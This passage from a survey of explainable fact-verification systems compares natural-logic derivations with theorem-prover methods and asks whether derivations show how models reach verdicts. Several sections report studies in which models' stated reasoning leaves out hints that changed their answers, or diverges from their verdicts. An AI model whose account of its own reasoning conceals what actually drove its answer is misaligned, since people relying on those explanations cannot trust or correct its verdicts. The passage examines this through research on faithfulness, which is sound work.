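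ProoFVer might accidentally avoid approving some of the other claims. If it left "or some other European countries" unpaired, its training rules would treat the phrase as an extra detail and assign reverse entailment. That operator is wrong because the phrase makes the claim weaker, not more specific, but it would lead to the more cautious verdict of "not enough information". A better operator would therefore make the system more likely to approve the misleading claim.

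A natural-logic proof can support a claim that is true but misleading. MacCartney and Manning treat the step from "every" to "some" as forward entailment. Evidence that every patient in a trial recovered therefore supports the claim that some patients recovered, but most readers of that claim would conclude that others did not.

TabVer's treatment of numbers shows that operators can take account of what people normally infer. People normally understand "2 goals" as "no more than 2", so TabVer defines "5 goals" and "2 goals" as an alternation. It therefore refutes a claim that someone scored 2 goals when the evidence shows 5, even though that person did, strictly speaking, score 2. A system could treat "every" and "some" the same way if it read "some" as "some but not all", but it would then wrongly refute claims where "some" means "at least some". The problem also lies partly in how the task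 is defined, because none of the three verdicts suits a claim that is true but misleading.

### Checking what the claim implies

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model would list the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim, and the logic-based system would check each one against the evidence. The claim's score would depend on the share of these conclusions that passed. For the claim about France or other countries, the list would include the possibility of higher tariffs elsewhere. The evidence doesn't establish this, so the score would fall.

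They didn't test this proposal, and they acknowledge that the model could invent irrelevant or socially biased conclusions. They suggest asking the model how confident it is in each conclusion, then dropping the doubtful ones or giving them less weight. Scoring a claim by the share of its conclusions that pass can also hide a serious error. If a model lists nine harmless conclusions and one seriously false one, the claim still scores 90%. The failed conclusion would be more useful to a reviewer than the score.

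The paper also answers three objections. One is that a fact-checker could keep the logical test and add a second test for misleading claims. Chan and colleagues reply that a fact-checker requiring claims to pass both tests would reject conclusions that people reasonably accept. For example, people who hear that the US central bank might raise interest rates by 0.5% normally accept that it might not, although this doesn't follow logically. This reply is weaker against a system with three verdicts, which would label such a conclusion "not enough information" rather than "refuted".

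Another objection is that people who spread misinformation prefer simple false statements to carefully constructed true ones. The paper responds that automated systems could learn to write technically valid claims that get past logic-based filters. This is possible, but the paper offers no evidence that it happens. The example with "every" and "some" is a better reason to worry, since writers can mislead this way unintentionally.

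Chan and colleagues doubt that users would inspect the logical steps of a derivation consistently or recognise a misleading claim from them, especially when they have many claims to check. This doubt counts against the objection closest to a derivation's purpose, that users could read the steps and decide for themselves. If users asked a language model to interpret the steps, they would again depend on a model to notice the problem.

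For the tariff claim, a derivation would at least show "France" next to "France or some other European countries". A reader could see that the evidence mentions only France and wonder why the claim adds other countries. But forward entailment is the correct label for that pair, so a reader who only checks the steps for mistakes won't find one.

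## What do other kinds of machine-checked proof offer a fact-checker?

Natural logic can't get from "not every witness lied" to "some witnesses didn't lie" in small edits, but a theorem prover can do it easily. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of one formula from others. In first-order logic, the two sentences become:

- ¬∀x (Witness(x) → Lied(x))
- ∃x (Witness(x) ∧ ¬Lied(x))

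The first means "it is not true that, for every x, if x is a witness, then x lied". The second means "there is an x that is a witness and did not lie". A prover can derive either from the other. It could also handle the claim that *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, because ¬Drama(psych) contradicts Drama(psych). Related programs called SMT solvers can also do arithmetic, so they could compare the dates in the North Vietnam claim.

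But claims and evidence are in ordinary language, so a language model has to translate them into formulas first. The prover can't check whether the formulas mean the same as the sentences.

### FOLK: formulas without a prover

FOLK, an early system presented in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023), uses the notation of first-order logic but no prover. A language model splits a claim into predicates joined by "and". In one example, the claim is that Lubabalo Kondlo won a silver medal at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, an event inaugurated in Beijing in July 2011. FOLK produces two predicates, Won(Lubabalo Kondlo, a silver medal) and another called "Inaugurated" that lists the event, the date and the city.

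FOLK then writes a question about each predicate, takes the answer from the top Google result, and asks the model whether the predicate is true. The claim is supported only if every predicate is true. Here the second predicate is false because the source gives the date as December 2011.

The predicates are in effect a checklist, since the language model makes every judgement, including the final one. The list is still useful to a reader. In this example, FOLK's prose explanation wrongly gives the date as December 2012, while the notes on the predicates have the right year. The first predicate is also flawed, because it leaves out the event the medal was for, although FOLK's question about it includes the event.

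Using GPT-3.5, FOLK had the highest F1 on six of seven tasks with claims from HoVer, FEVEROUS and SciFact-Open, a larger version of SciFact. On SciFact-Open it scored 67.59, compared with 63.39 for step-by-step reasoning from the same kind of search results. Wang and Shu sampled only 100 claims per dataset, so a gap of this size could be due to chance. Unlike FOLK, the four later systems below use a prover or a similar program, but their developers tested them on problems other than fact-checking.

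### Four ways to check the reasoning

In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) use a language model and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to find and repair gaps in explanations. In one problem, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin, the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument, and the explanation is that a violin is an instrument. The model translates all three into formulas, and Isabelle tries to prove the hypothesis. If Isabelle can't, the model drafts a proof, Isabelle identifies the step that doesn't work, and the model rewrites the explanation. This can happen up to ten times.

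With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the share of explanations that led to a proof rose from 41% to 95% on e-SNLI, which has everyday sentence pairs like this one. It rose from 17% to 90% on QASC and from 7% to 73% on WorldTree, both sets of school science questions. Each test had 100 problems.

These figures don't show that the explanations became more accurate, because the model can add whatever the proof needs. In one case, Isabelle couldn't prove that some viruses have a coating of phospholipids until the model added that an envelope is a type of coating. That addition is reasonable, but Isabelle would also have accepted a false one.

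**Grading each step.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PCRLLM*, make a model state the premises, rule and conclusion of every step, which a reasoning program then grades. They use Non-Axiomatic Logic, whose two basic relations resemble forward entailment and equivalence. Each statement also has a frequency f and a confidence c, based on the amounts of evidence for it (w⁺) and against it (w⁻):

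f = w⁺ / (w⁺ + w⁻)  and  c = (w⁺ + w⁻) / (w⁺ + w⁻ + 1)

Three pieces of evidence for a statement and one against give a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. This grading could suit a fact-checker whose sources disagree. But some of the rules, such as induction, only make a conclusion more likely, so a conclusion with a high grade can be false even if its premises are true.

The test was also limited, with 100 generated two-step problems about made-up terms and models of at most 3 billion parameters. In many settings, fewer than 20% of the answers counted as valid, even with fairly loose grading. The models can also invent premises, which Li and colleagues leave users to accept or reject by hand.

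**Training on checked steps.** PROOF-R1, which Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, uses a solver while the model is learning. Each step cites earlier statements φ₁, …, φₙ and draws a conclusion c. The solver tests whether

φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ∧ ¬c

can be true. If it can't, c follows from the cited statements, and later steps can rely on it. The training program also traces the final answer back through the steps it depends on, and only those steps earn credit when the answer is right.

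The table shows results for two models on ProverQA, a set of generated logic problems.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | GLM-Z1-9B, before | GLM-Z1-9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46.30% | 53.95% | 71.76% | 89.33% |
| Steps that follow from what they cite | 50.11% | 54.72% | 82.64% | 95.01% |
| Steps that correctly apply the rule they name | 9.20% | 23.02% | 52.47% | 87.26% |

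Even after training, nearly half of the Llama model's steps don't follow. The solver seems very reliable. When Zhang and colleagues rechecked about 31,000 steps with a second solver, the two agreed whenever both reached a decision. But the problems' premises are already written as formulas, so these results don't measure how well a model would translate a news article into formulas.

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) have a language model write a proof in ordinary sentences and answer "true", "false" or "uncertain". Their system translates each step separately, and a prover checks whether the step follows from the statements it cites. If the model answered "uncertain", the prover then tries to settle the question using the premises and the steps that passed.

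The system averaged 88.4% accuracy across five language models on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method. On ProverQA the figures were 78.8% and 73.9%. Canoğlu and Qara note that ordinary inference datasets lack the explicit logical structure their method needs, and most evidence in fact-checking probably lacks it too.

The prover never changes a confident "true" or "false", so the system can return an answer whose proof has failed, whereas in a natural-logic derivation the automaton always determines the verdict. Steps that fail the prover's check can still warn a reader that the answer may be wrong. On FOLIO, the models' own answers were right 87.4% of the time when every step passed and 78.5% when only some did.

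### One claim in both formats

One FOLIO problem asks whether Beijing is in southern China, given the premise that it is in Northern China. A natural-logic derivation could be:

| Claim span | Evidence span | Operator | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is located in | Beijing is located in | equivalence | supported |
| southern China | Northern China | alternation | refuted |

A first-order version could be:

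| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LocatedIn(beijing, northern_china) | evidence |
| 2 | LocatedIn(beijing, southern_china) | claim |
| 3 | ∀x (LocatedIn(x, northern_china) → ¬LocatedIn(x, southern_china)) | background knowledge |

From line 1 alone, a prover can't prove line 2 or its negation, so the verdict is "not enough information". With line 3, it can prove the negation, and the verdict is "refuted". FOLIO's answer is "uncertain" because the premises include nothing like line 3. In Canoğlu and Qara's test, a model answered "false". The prover rejected the step, but the system kept the answer because the model's confidence was high.

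Both formats need the assumption that a place in the north can't also be in the south. In the first-order version it is on its own line, so a reader can question it and might notice that it is too broad, since a long railway can be in both regions. The natural-logic version contains it only in the word "alternation", which a reader could easily miss. *VeriCoT* (2025) uses a solver to check a model's step-by-step reasoning. When a premise like line 3 is missing, it looks for one in the source text or in common sense and returns it for inspection.

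The natural-logic version, by contrast, lets a reader compare its spans with the original sentences word for word, because nobody has translated them into formulas. In the first-order version, the reader also has to confirm that lines 1 and 2 mean the same as the sentences, which is easy here but can be much harder with longer sentences.

### How often the translation goes wrong

Canoğlu and Qara also tested the simpler method of translating a whole problem at once and accepting whatever the prover proves. When the prover proved a statement, the dataset's answer was also "true" 100% of the time on ProofWriter, whose generated sentences are very simple, but only 90.7% of the time on FOLIO and 82.0% on ProverQA. A few of the datasets' answers may be wrong, and Canoğlu and Qara believe one in FOLIO is. Even so, a formal proof doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when a language model has written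 the formulas.

Some proofs fail because the text leaves out something obvious. One ProverQA problem is about a snake called Forest, but the premises don't explicitly include the fact that Forest is a snake, so the prover couldn't apply a rule about snakes. The translation also had separate predicates for "carnivorous" and "carnivorous snake", which a prover treats as unrelated. The proof works only if someone adds both that Forest is a snake and that, if Forest is carnivorous, it is a carnivorous snake.

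Contradictions are more dangerous, because a prover can prove anything from contradictory premises. In one ProverQA problem, everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. Here "or" means one but not both, but the translation into formulas also allowed both. Michelle does both, so the formulas imply that she can express herself, which contradicts another premise that she can't. The prover then "proved" that Michelle is creative, when the right answer was that she isn't.

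Contradictions like this caused most of the errors in the prover's second attempts. The prover changed 378 "uncertain" answers and got 52 of them wrong, 41 because the formulas contradicted each other. Another 28 answers came from contradictory formulas but were right only by luck.

This matters for fact-checking because sources often disagree. Suppose a system translated two abstracts into formulas, one stating that lopinavir/ritonavir works and the other that it doesn't. A prover given both formulas could "prove" any claim about any drug. A natural-logic derivation can't fail this way because it follows a single path through the automaton. Quan and colleagues guard against the problem by having Isabelle try to prove a falsehood from the formulas. If it succeeds, the formulas are contradictory, and the language model has to revise them.

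A prover has no such test for a wrong quantifier, such as "all" in place of "some", so Quan and colleagues have a language model compare the quantifiers with what is true in the world. When they removed this check, DeepSeek-V3's explanations led to proofs about as often as before, at rates of 96%, 93% and 70% on the three datasets. But people who inspected 100 sets of formulas from each dataset found quantifier errors in 16%, 35% and 38% of them, more than with the check in place. Counting successful proofs therefore did not reveal that the translations had become worse.

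Quan and colleagues also measure translation quality by turning the formulas back into sentences and comparing these with the originals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.79 on e-SNLI but only 0.60 on WorldTree. The comparison can reveal missing content, but a single wrong "all" might barely change the score.

Some methods of repairing a translation wouldn't work for a fact-checker. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), for example, repeats a translation when the prover's result contradicts the known right answer, which a fact-checker doesn't have. Other researchers are developing ways to verify the translation itself, as in *FOL-Proof* (2026).

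None of these papers counts wrong formulas and wrong natural-logic operators on the same claims, so we don't know which kind of error is more common.

### What is left for the reader

| Method | What it formalises | What the machine guarantees | What a person still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-logic derivation | The relation between each pair of spans | The verdict follows from the operators | The pairs and the operators |
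| FOLK | The claim, as a list of predicates | Nothing | Whether the list covers the claim, and every judgement |
| Quan and colleagues | Premise, explanation and hypothesis | The hypothesis follows from the other formulas | The translation, and whether the explanation is true |
| Li and colleagues | Each reasoning step | The grade reflects how closely the step follows the rules | Whether each premise comes from the source |
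| Zhang and colleagues | Each reasoning step, from premises already in formulas | Accepted steps follow from the premises | Whether the supplied formulas match the text and are consistent |
| Canoğlu and Qara | Each step, and the whole problem if the model is uncertain | Accepted steps follow from the statements they cite | The translation, and any confident answer without a complete proof |

First-order logic is most useful when a claim depends on a chain of facts or on words like "every" and "neither", but most FEVER claims don't. The hard part is usually deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing. A prover can't help with that, because it is already decided when the sentences are translated into logic.

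The formulas can also be hard to read. Quan and colleagues' system translates "A woman is playing an instrument" as:

∃x y e. Woman x ∧ Instrument y ∧ Playing e ∧ Agent e x ∧ Patient e y

Here e is an event of playing, x is whoever does the playing, and y is what they play. In natural logic, a reader would see "the violin" next to "an instrument", with the label "forward entailment". None of these papers tested whether people without training in logic could find mistakes in either format, though it seems obvious that most people would find the natural-logic version easier. Chan and colleagues doubt that users can review formal reasoning, but they don't test this either. Natural logic has its own technical vocabulary, and someone who confuses forward with reverse entailment could approve a wrong verdict.

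Canoğlu and Qara's system avoids the notation by writing its steps as ordinary sentences, such as "Beijing is not located in southern China", and recording whether each one passed the prover. This is probably the easiest of the first-order formats to read. But the prover checks a formula rather than the sentence itself, so if the translation between them is wrong, the reader sees a correct-looking sentence marked as proved, with no sign that the proof was of something else.

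Chan and colleagues argue that training models to conform strictly to formal logic may make them worse at recognising what people normally infer from a sentence, and so at noticing claims that are true but misleading. They offer no experiment to support this, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test PROOF-R1 for this effect.

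## Does the derivation show how the model reached its verdict?

The automaton guarantees that a verdict follows from the operators in the proof, but a network could compute the verdict in some other way and then generate operators that lead to it.

### "Faithful by construction"

Krishna and colleagues call ProoFVer's derivations "faithful by construction". Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

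1. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the information that determined the decision.
2. In ProoFVer, the operators alone determine the verdict.
3. So a derivation, which lists the operators, is a faithful explanation of the verdict.

The second premise also holds for QA-NatVer and Zero-NatVer, and it gives them a guarantee that free-text explanations lack. In the Prague Castle derivation, changing the operator for "feeds" and "attracting" from independence to equivalence changes the verdict to "supported", and changing it to alternation changes the verdict to "refuted". Because the rule is fixed, we know this without running an experiment.

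But the guarantee covers only the step from operators to verdict. The automaton doesn't use the spans, so replacing every phrase with nonsense would leave the verdict unchanged. The guarantee also doesn't explain why the network assigned the independence operator. The network may have compared "feeds" with "attracting", or it may have classified the whole claim as unsettled and then placed the operator to fit that verdict.

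A system can satisfy the second premise without reading the evidence. Suppose a programmer takes a classifier that never reads the evidence and adds a few lines of code that write equivalence when the classifier outputs "supported", negation when it outputs "refuted", and independence otherwise. The automaton then turns each operator back into the original verdict. The operators alone determine this system's verdicts, but its derivations would mislead anyone who took them for comparisons with the evidence.

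The three real systems allow this to different degrees. QA-NatVer allows it least when choosing an operator, because its model receives only two spans. ProoFVer has the whole text available, and Zero-NatVer uses comments on the whole text to narrow the options before it chooses.

### How often the steps are right

Aly and colleagues measured the quality of the steps directly. They chose 20 claims on which QA-NatVer and the fully trained ProoFVer gave the same verdict, and had three people judge the 114 operators in the two systems' derivations. All three agreed on 84.8% of the operators.

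| | QA-NatVer | ProoFVer |
|---|---|---|
| Operators judged correct | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| Identical spans labelled equivalence | 100% | 83.7% |
| Verdict accuracy on FEVER | 64.0% or 70.3%, depending on the language model | 78.5% |
| Chance that three steps are all correct, if errors are independent | 68% | 25% |

The system with more accurate verdicts had less accurate steps. The last row cubes the first (0.878³ ≈ 0.68 and 0.634³ ≈ 0.25) to represent a three-step derivation, which is a realistic length because these derivations average just under three operators each.

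Errors probably aren't independent. If they cluster in a few derivations, more of the others are entirely correct. But when all derivations have the same length, the share that are entirely correct can't exceed the share of correct operators, which is 63.4% for ProoFVer. Its verdicts are right 78.5% of the time, so if the sample is typical, at least 15% of ProoFVer's derivations on FEVER reach the right verdict despite a wrong step. If errors are independent, more than half do.

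The sample has only about 57 operators per system, so the margin of error is about 9 points for QA-NatVer and 13 for ProoFVer. The 24-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance. The sample also excludes claims on which the two systems disagreed.

Some wrong steps don't affect the verdict, such as using equivalence instead of forward entailment while the automaton is in the "supported" state. ProoFVer's errors on identical spans are more worrying. Of 9,832 pairs with identical claim and evidence spans, it gave 1,274 (13%) the independence operator, which always makes the verdict "not enough information". It gave about 3% another wrong operator. In one case, ProoFVer failed to label "Highway" as equivalent to "Highway" but still reached the correct verdict, "refuted".

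Aly and colleagues suggest that ProoFVer learned "shortcuts" to the right verdict from its noisy training data. The rules that produced this data labelled identical wording as equivalent, so the model probably didn't copy these errors from its training examples. But the errors could also be random, and the counts don't show which explanation is right.

### How a verdict could shape its own derivation

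Each system's design would allow a verdict to influence the operators that are supposed to explain it, but none of the three papers tested whether this happens.

When Krishna and colleagues built ProoFVer's training data, they used the known verdict to help decide which derivations to keep and which operators to assign. For example, if an annotator had paraphrased a Wikipedia sentence to make the claim, they assigned the paraphrased phrase equivalence if the claim was supported, alternation if it was refuted and independence if it was unsettled. ProoFVer doesn't receive the verdict when it checks a new claim, but it could learn to infer one from the whole text and then write operators to match.

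In one experiment without FEVER's annotation logs, accuracy fell to 58.29%. This drop doesn't measure the effect of the filter that required the right verdict, because that filter stayed in place.

If anything, the drop is weak evidence against the shortcut theory. The logs were mostly used to choose between two sequences of operators that both led to the right verdict. Making that choice arbitrarily should have little effect on a model that predicts a verdict first and then generates any operators that lead to it. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because inconsistent examples make most patterns harder to learn.

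ProoFVer also can't be relying only on the claim's wording, since it did well on Symmetric FEVER.

To choose a derivation, QA-NatVer adds the probability of the model's direct verdict to the average probability of its operators. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points without the direct verdict.

The direct verdict can easily outweigh the operators. An operator needs a probability above 0.5 to qualify, and independence counts as 0.5, so the operator average can only vary between 0.5 and 1, while the direct verdict's probability can vary between 0 and 1. Suppose one derivation's operators average 0.90 and lead to "not enough information", which has a direct probability of 0.2. Another derivation's operators average 0.65 and lead to "refuted", which has a direct probability of 0.7. The totals are 1.10 and 1.35, so QA-NatVer chooses the second derivation even though its operators are less probable. Readers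 can't see that a direct verdict was involved.

The direct verdict can only affect which derivation the system selects from those the operators allow. If all of those derivations end in "refuted", the system returns "refuted" regardless of the direct verdict.

In Zero-NatVer, Strong and colleagues use the model's comments to limit which operators are possible. If every comment indicates support, the verdict can only be "supported" or "not enough information". After the first comment that indicates refutation, the automaton has to leave "supported", and only a later negation can return it there. The comments therefore do much to determine the verdict before any questions about operators, but they don't appear in the derivation.

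Removing the comments' influence cost 6.78 points of accuracy on average, but the effect varied widely:

| Dataset | Accuracy lost without the comments | Accuracy of the same model's direct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | 14.79 points | 78.18% |
| Climate-FEVER | 7.46 points | 58.58% |
| SciFact | 3.33 points | 57.00% |
| HoVer | 1.54 points | 57.00% |

The comments helped most on the datasets where the model's direct verdicts were most accurate, as one would expect if the comments carried a direct verdict into the derivation. However, four datasets are too few to show much.

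A good reply to these objections is that the extra context may simply make the operators more accurate. Strong and colleagues introduced the comments because two spans often contain too little information, as with "was published before". A careful human would read the whole claim too. Aly and colleagues treat the direct verdict as a judgement on the largest possible span, which can help to identify the best way to divide the claim.

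The three experiments can't separate these explanations because they measure only verdict accuracy, which would rise in either case. A better experiment would have people judge the operators produced with and without the extra context. If both the operators and the verdicts improve, the context is working as intended. If only the verdicts improve, the derivations are probably being fitted to the verdicts.

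### How free-text reasoning compares

Researchers have tested chain-of-thought reasoning much more thoroughly than derivations. A common method is to add a misleading hint to a question. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version, which uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The score is

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers where the reasoning admits the hint's influence) / (all answers that switched to the hinted one).

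A low rate means that the reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, and the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young cites earlier tests that found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Such figures depend on who or what judges the reasoning. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

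A model's private reasoning can also differ from the answer it presents. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in its visible answer. A keyword search identified the mentions, so a mention doesn't always mean the model acknowledged the hint's influence. Zero-NatVer has a similar gap by design, because its comments affect the verdict but the reader sees only the derivation.

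Other experiments test whether changing the reasoning changes the answer. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studies a model that navigates using images and instructions. Replacing the model's reasoning with a fixed text cut its navigation score from 72.14% to 11.84%. Plausible but wrong reasoning lowered the score by a similar amount, so the model was following the reasoning's conclusions.

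Whether a derivation shows how the model reached its verdict may depend on whether the model needed the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it, and that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. This suggests that derivations for easy claims are less likely to be faithful. On PubHealth, Llama3-8B was more accurate without a derivation than with one, so it didn't need the derivation to judge those claims.

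*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training a model to score better on one measure of faithfulness didn't always improve its scores on others. A good score on one measure would therefore be weak evidence that a system's stated reasoning is faithful.

A model can write a chain of thought and then give a verdict that doesn't depend on it. Derivations rule out this kind of unfaithfulness because the automaton computes the verdict from the operators. They don't prevent a hidden influence, such as a hint, from shaping the reasoning, and they are even worse than prose at revealing it because a list of spans and operators has no place to mention it. Every derivation would score zero on a test of whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint, so researchers would have to measure whether the hint changed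 the operators instead.

### When models ignore their own checklists

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the published test that comes closest to one on derivations. The researchers had 12 language models write a structured intermediate step and then a decision, on tasks where a fixed rule determines the decision from that step. In one task, based on the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, the model answers a checklist of yes/no questions about a claim before giving a verdict. The researchers then edited the checklist so that the rule required a different verdict, and asked the model to decide again.

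Let m be the model's checklist, y its verdict, and C the rule. Let m* be the edited checklist and y* the model's new verdict. The study reports two scores:

- Consistency is the share of cases where y = C(m).
- Strong faithfulness is the share where y = C(m) and also y* = C(m*).

On AVeriTeC, the models averaged about 70% on consistency but less than 50% on strong faithfulness. The largest, Qwen3-235B, fell from 45% to 10%. The models judged these claims with 82% accuracy without a checklist, which suggests they often got the verdict directly from the claim and evidence.

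Somov and colleagues then had the models pass the checklist to an external program that applied the rule. On AVeriTeC, the gap between the two scores shrank to 3 points or less for every model they tested this way. Natural-logic systems already work like this, because their automaton is an external program. The result is good evidence for this design over one in which a language model writes the operators and then states its own verdict.

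The external program only ensures that the verdict follows from the model's answers to the checklist. It doesn't show how the model arrived at those answers, just as a natural-logic proof doesn't show how the model arrived at its operators.

Another result shows that consistency between a model's checklist and its verdict doesn't prove that the model relied on the checklist. The researchers trained Qwen-3 8B to follow edited checklists. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its consistency from 72% to 93%. But its strong faithfulness, which measures reliance on the checklist, went from 31% to 29%.

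### Valid reasons that may not be the model's reasons

A step can also be correct without being the reason for the verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) studied explanations for 84 false health claims that each misrepresent a real scientific study. They split each explanation into reasoning paths, which link the study's findings to a specific fallacy in the claim, and compared these with expert fact-checkers' reasons. They then checked whether each unmatched path was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

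| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims marked incorrect, without the study | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Claims marked incorrect, with the full study | 75% | 73% | 45% |
| Reasoning paths that match an expert's | 19% | 10% | 12% |
| Paths that match or are otherwise valid | 82% | 80% | 87% |

Most of the models' reasons were valid but different from the experts'. A derivation that differs from an annotator's could likewise be correct. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest share of valid paths but was the least accurate on verdicts, so the quality of explanations and the accuracy of verdicts can diverge in either direction. (The paths come only from explanations that reached the right verdict.)

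The first two rows raise a question about faithfulness, which the evaluation wasn't designed to measure. All three models marked more claims incorrect without the study than with it. They may have remembered published fact-checks, or they may tend to reject suspicious-sounding health claims. Either would look like accuracy here, because every claim in the test is false. With the study, the models could have reached some verdicts the same way and then found valid reasons in the text.

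The validity figures are also somewhat uncertain. One of the researchers rechecked the paths that had failed the grounding test, knowing which model had produced each, and this raised the share that passed.

### Leakage through a readable middle step

Researchers in computer vision have studied a closely related problem in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people can understand, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use only those concepts to predict a label, such as the species. In a natural-logic system, the operators correspond to the concepts and the verdict corresponds to the label.

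The concepts can "leak", which means that they carry information about the label that isn't part of their meaning. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of this as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's prediction of it, Y is the label, and I measures how much one variable reveals about another. A model might, for example, report slightly different probabilities of "red wings" for two species whose wings are equally red. The next stage can use that difference to tell them apart, although it has nothing to do with wing colour.

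Operators allow less leakage than probabilities do, because a system has to choose one of six. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage still occurs with yes/no concepts, though it is weaker. A single operator is also enough to convey any of the three verdicts.

Natural-logic systems have two known causes of leakage. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage arises when the concepts don't fully determine the label. The three systems skip projection and have no cover operator, so correct operators on short spans sometimes lead to the wrong verdict, as in the earlier example of a novel that is "not a short story". Training that rewards the right verdict therefore sometimes rewards the wrong operator.

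The other cause is training on concepts and labels together, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) links to significant leakage. Aly and colleagues train QA-NatVer's model on questions about operators and questions about verdicts at the same time.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

Λ = max(accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with true concepts, 0).

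People could test the derivations by correcting every operator and running the automaton again. If the corrected derivations gave fewer right verdicts than the originals, the original operators must have carried information besides their stated meaning. A reviewer who fixed a mistake could also turn a right verdict into a wrong one, as could happen with the last pair in Zero-NatVer's derivation about *Oliver Twist*.

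*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, so QA-NatVer's 87.8% doesn't rule out leakage. The paper builds on a test that uses only concepts known to be irrelevant to the label. If the label can still be inferred from a model's predictions of those concepts, the predictions are leaking.

Identical spans would suit this test well because their correct operator is always equivalence, whatever the verdict. ProoFVer gave 1,274 such pairs the independence operator. If these errors were random, "not enough information" should be the right verdict for those claims about as often as for other claims with identical spans. If it is the right verdict much more often, ProoFVer probably chose the operator to fit a verdict it had reached another way. The test would need only ProoFVer's existing output and FEVER's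 labels.

### Experiments that would give an answer

Somov and colleagues edited checklists and checked the verdict. Doing the same with the operators would be pointless here because the automaton always passes this test. Useful experiments would change something that comes before the operators and measure the effect on them.

| System | Change | Sign that the verdict shapes the derivation |
|---|---|---|
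| Any | Change one phrase in the claim so that the verdict changes | Operators for unrelated pairs change too |
| ProoFVer | Force a wrong operator early in the derivation | Later operators compensate and restore the original verdict |
| QA-NatVer | Replace the direct verdict's probabilities with ones that favour a different verdict | The system often chooses a different derivation |
| Zero-NatVer | Reverse the comment's sign of support or refutation, but keep the spans | The operator usually follows the comment |

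For the first experiment, one could change "feeds" to "attracts" in the Prague Castle claim. The second operator should then change from independence to equivalence, and the other three should stay the same. Symmetric FEVER already has pairs of examples that differ in this way, but the published results for natural-logic systems on that dataset include only verdicts.

The ProoFVer experiment adapts a method from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into a chain of thought to test whether the rest of the reasoning follows them. For example, the evidence supports the claim that Prague Castle attracts over 1.8 million visitors annually, but constrained decoding could force ProoFVer to label the first pair, "Prague Castle" and "Prague Castle", as negation. If the model judges the other pairs by their content, it will label them all equivalence, and the verdict will be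 "refuted". If it adds an unjustified second negation, which takes the automaton back to "supported", it is probably choosing labels to reach a particular verdict.

The experiments on QA-NatVer and Zero-NatVer would measure how much influence the hidden inputs have, but not whether that influence is harmful. People would still need to judge whether the operators become less accurate when those inputs change.

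Nobody appears to have published any of these experiments on a natural-logic fact-verification system. They would take fairly little work, since all three teams released their code.

A clear sign of influence would be easier to interpret than its absence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether models' explanations draw on a cue that changed their decisions, and it notes that finding no effect showed only that those particular interventions hadn't produced one. If ProoFVer didn't compensate for a forced negation, it might be judging each pair separately, or it might have inferred a verdict at the start and be unable to recover from an error it never encountered in training.

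## Can readers without training in logic follow the derivations?

A reviewer can use a derivation only if they can follow it, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its verdict. ProoFVer and QA-NatVer both tested this with forward prediction, in which people see an explanation and guess the model's verdict. Most guesses were right, but both experiments were small, and nearly all the participants worked or studied in a field close to the research.

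### Putting the operators into words

A name like "reverse entailment" means little to most people, so Krishna and colleagues replaced each operator with a short phrase. Aly and colleagues later used almost the same phrases.

| Operator | Phrase for a pair of spans | Phrase when one span is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Equivalent spans | |
| Forward entailment | Claim span follows from evidence span | New information from evidence |
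| Reverse entailment | Incomplete evidence | Incomplete evidence |
| Negation | Evidence span refutes claim span | Claim span negated |
| Alternation | Evidence span contradicts the claim span | |
| Independence | Unrelated claim span and evidence span | No related evidence found |

The phrase "incomplete evidence" is a good choice because readers don't have to work out which way an entailment runs. The phrases for negation and alternation mean almost the same thing in ordinary English, but the two operators have different effects once the automaton is in the "refuted" state.

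You can try the task with one of ProoFVer's published derivations. The claim is that the film *No Country for Old Men* "was selected as the best of 2007 by the grave digger". With the phrases in place of operators, the derivation would look roughly like this:

| Words in the claim | Words in the evidence | Relation |
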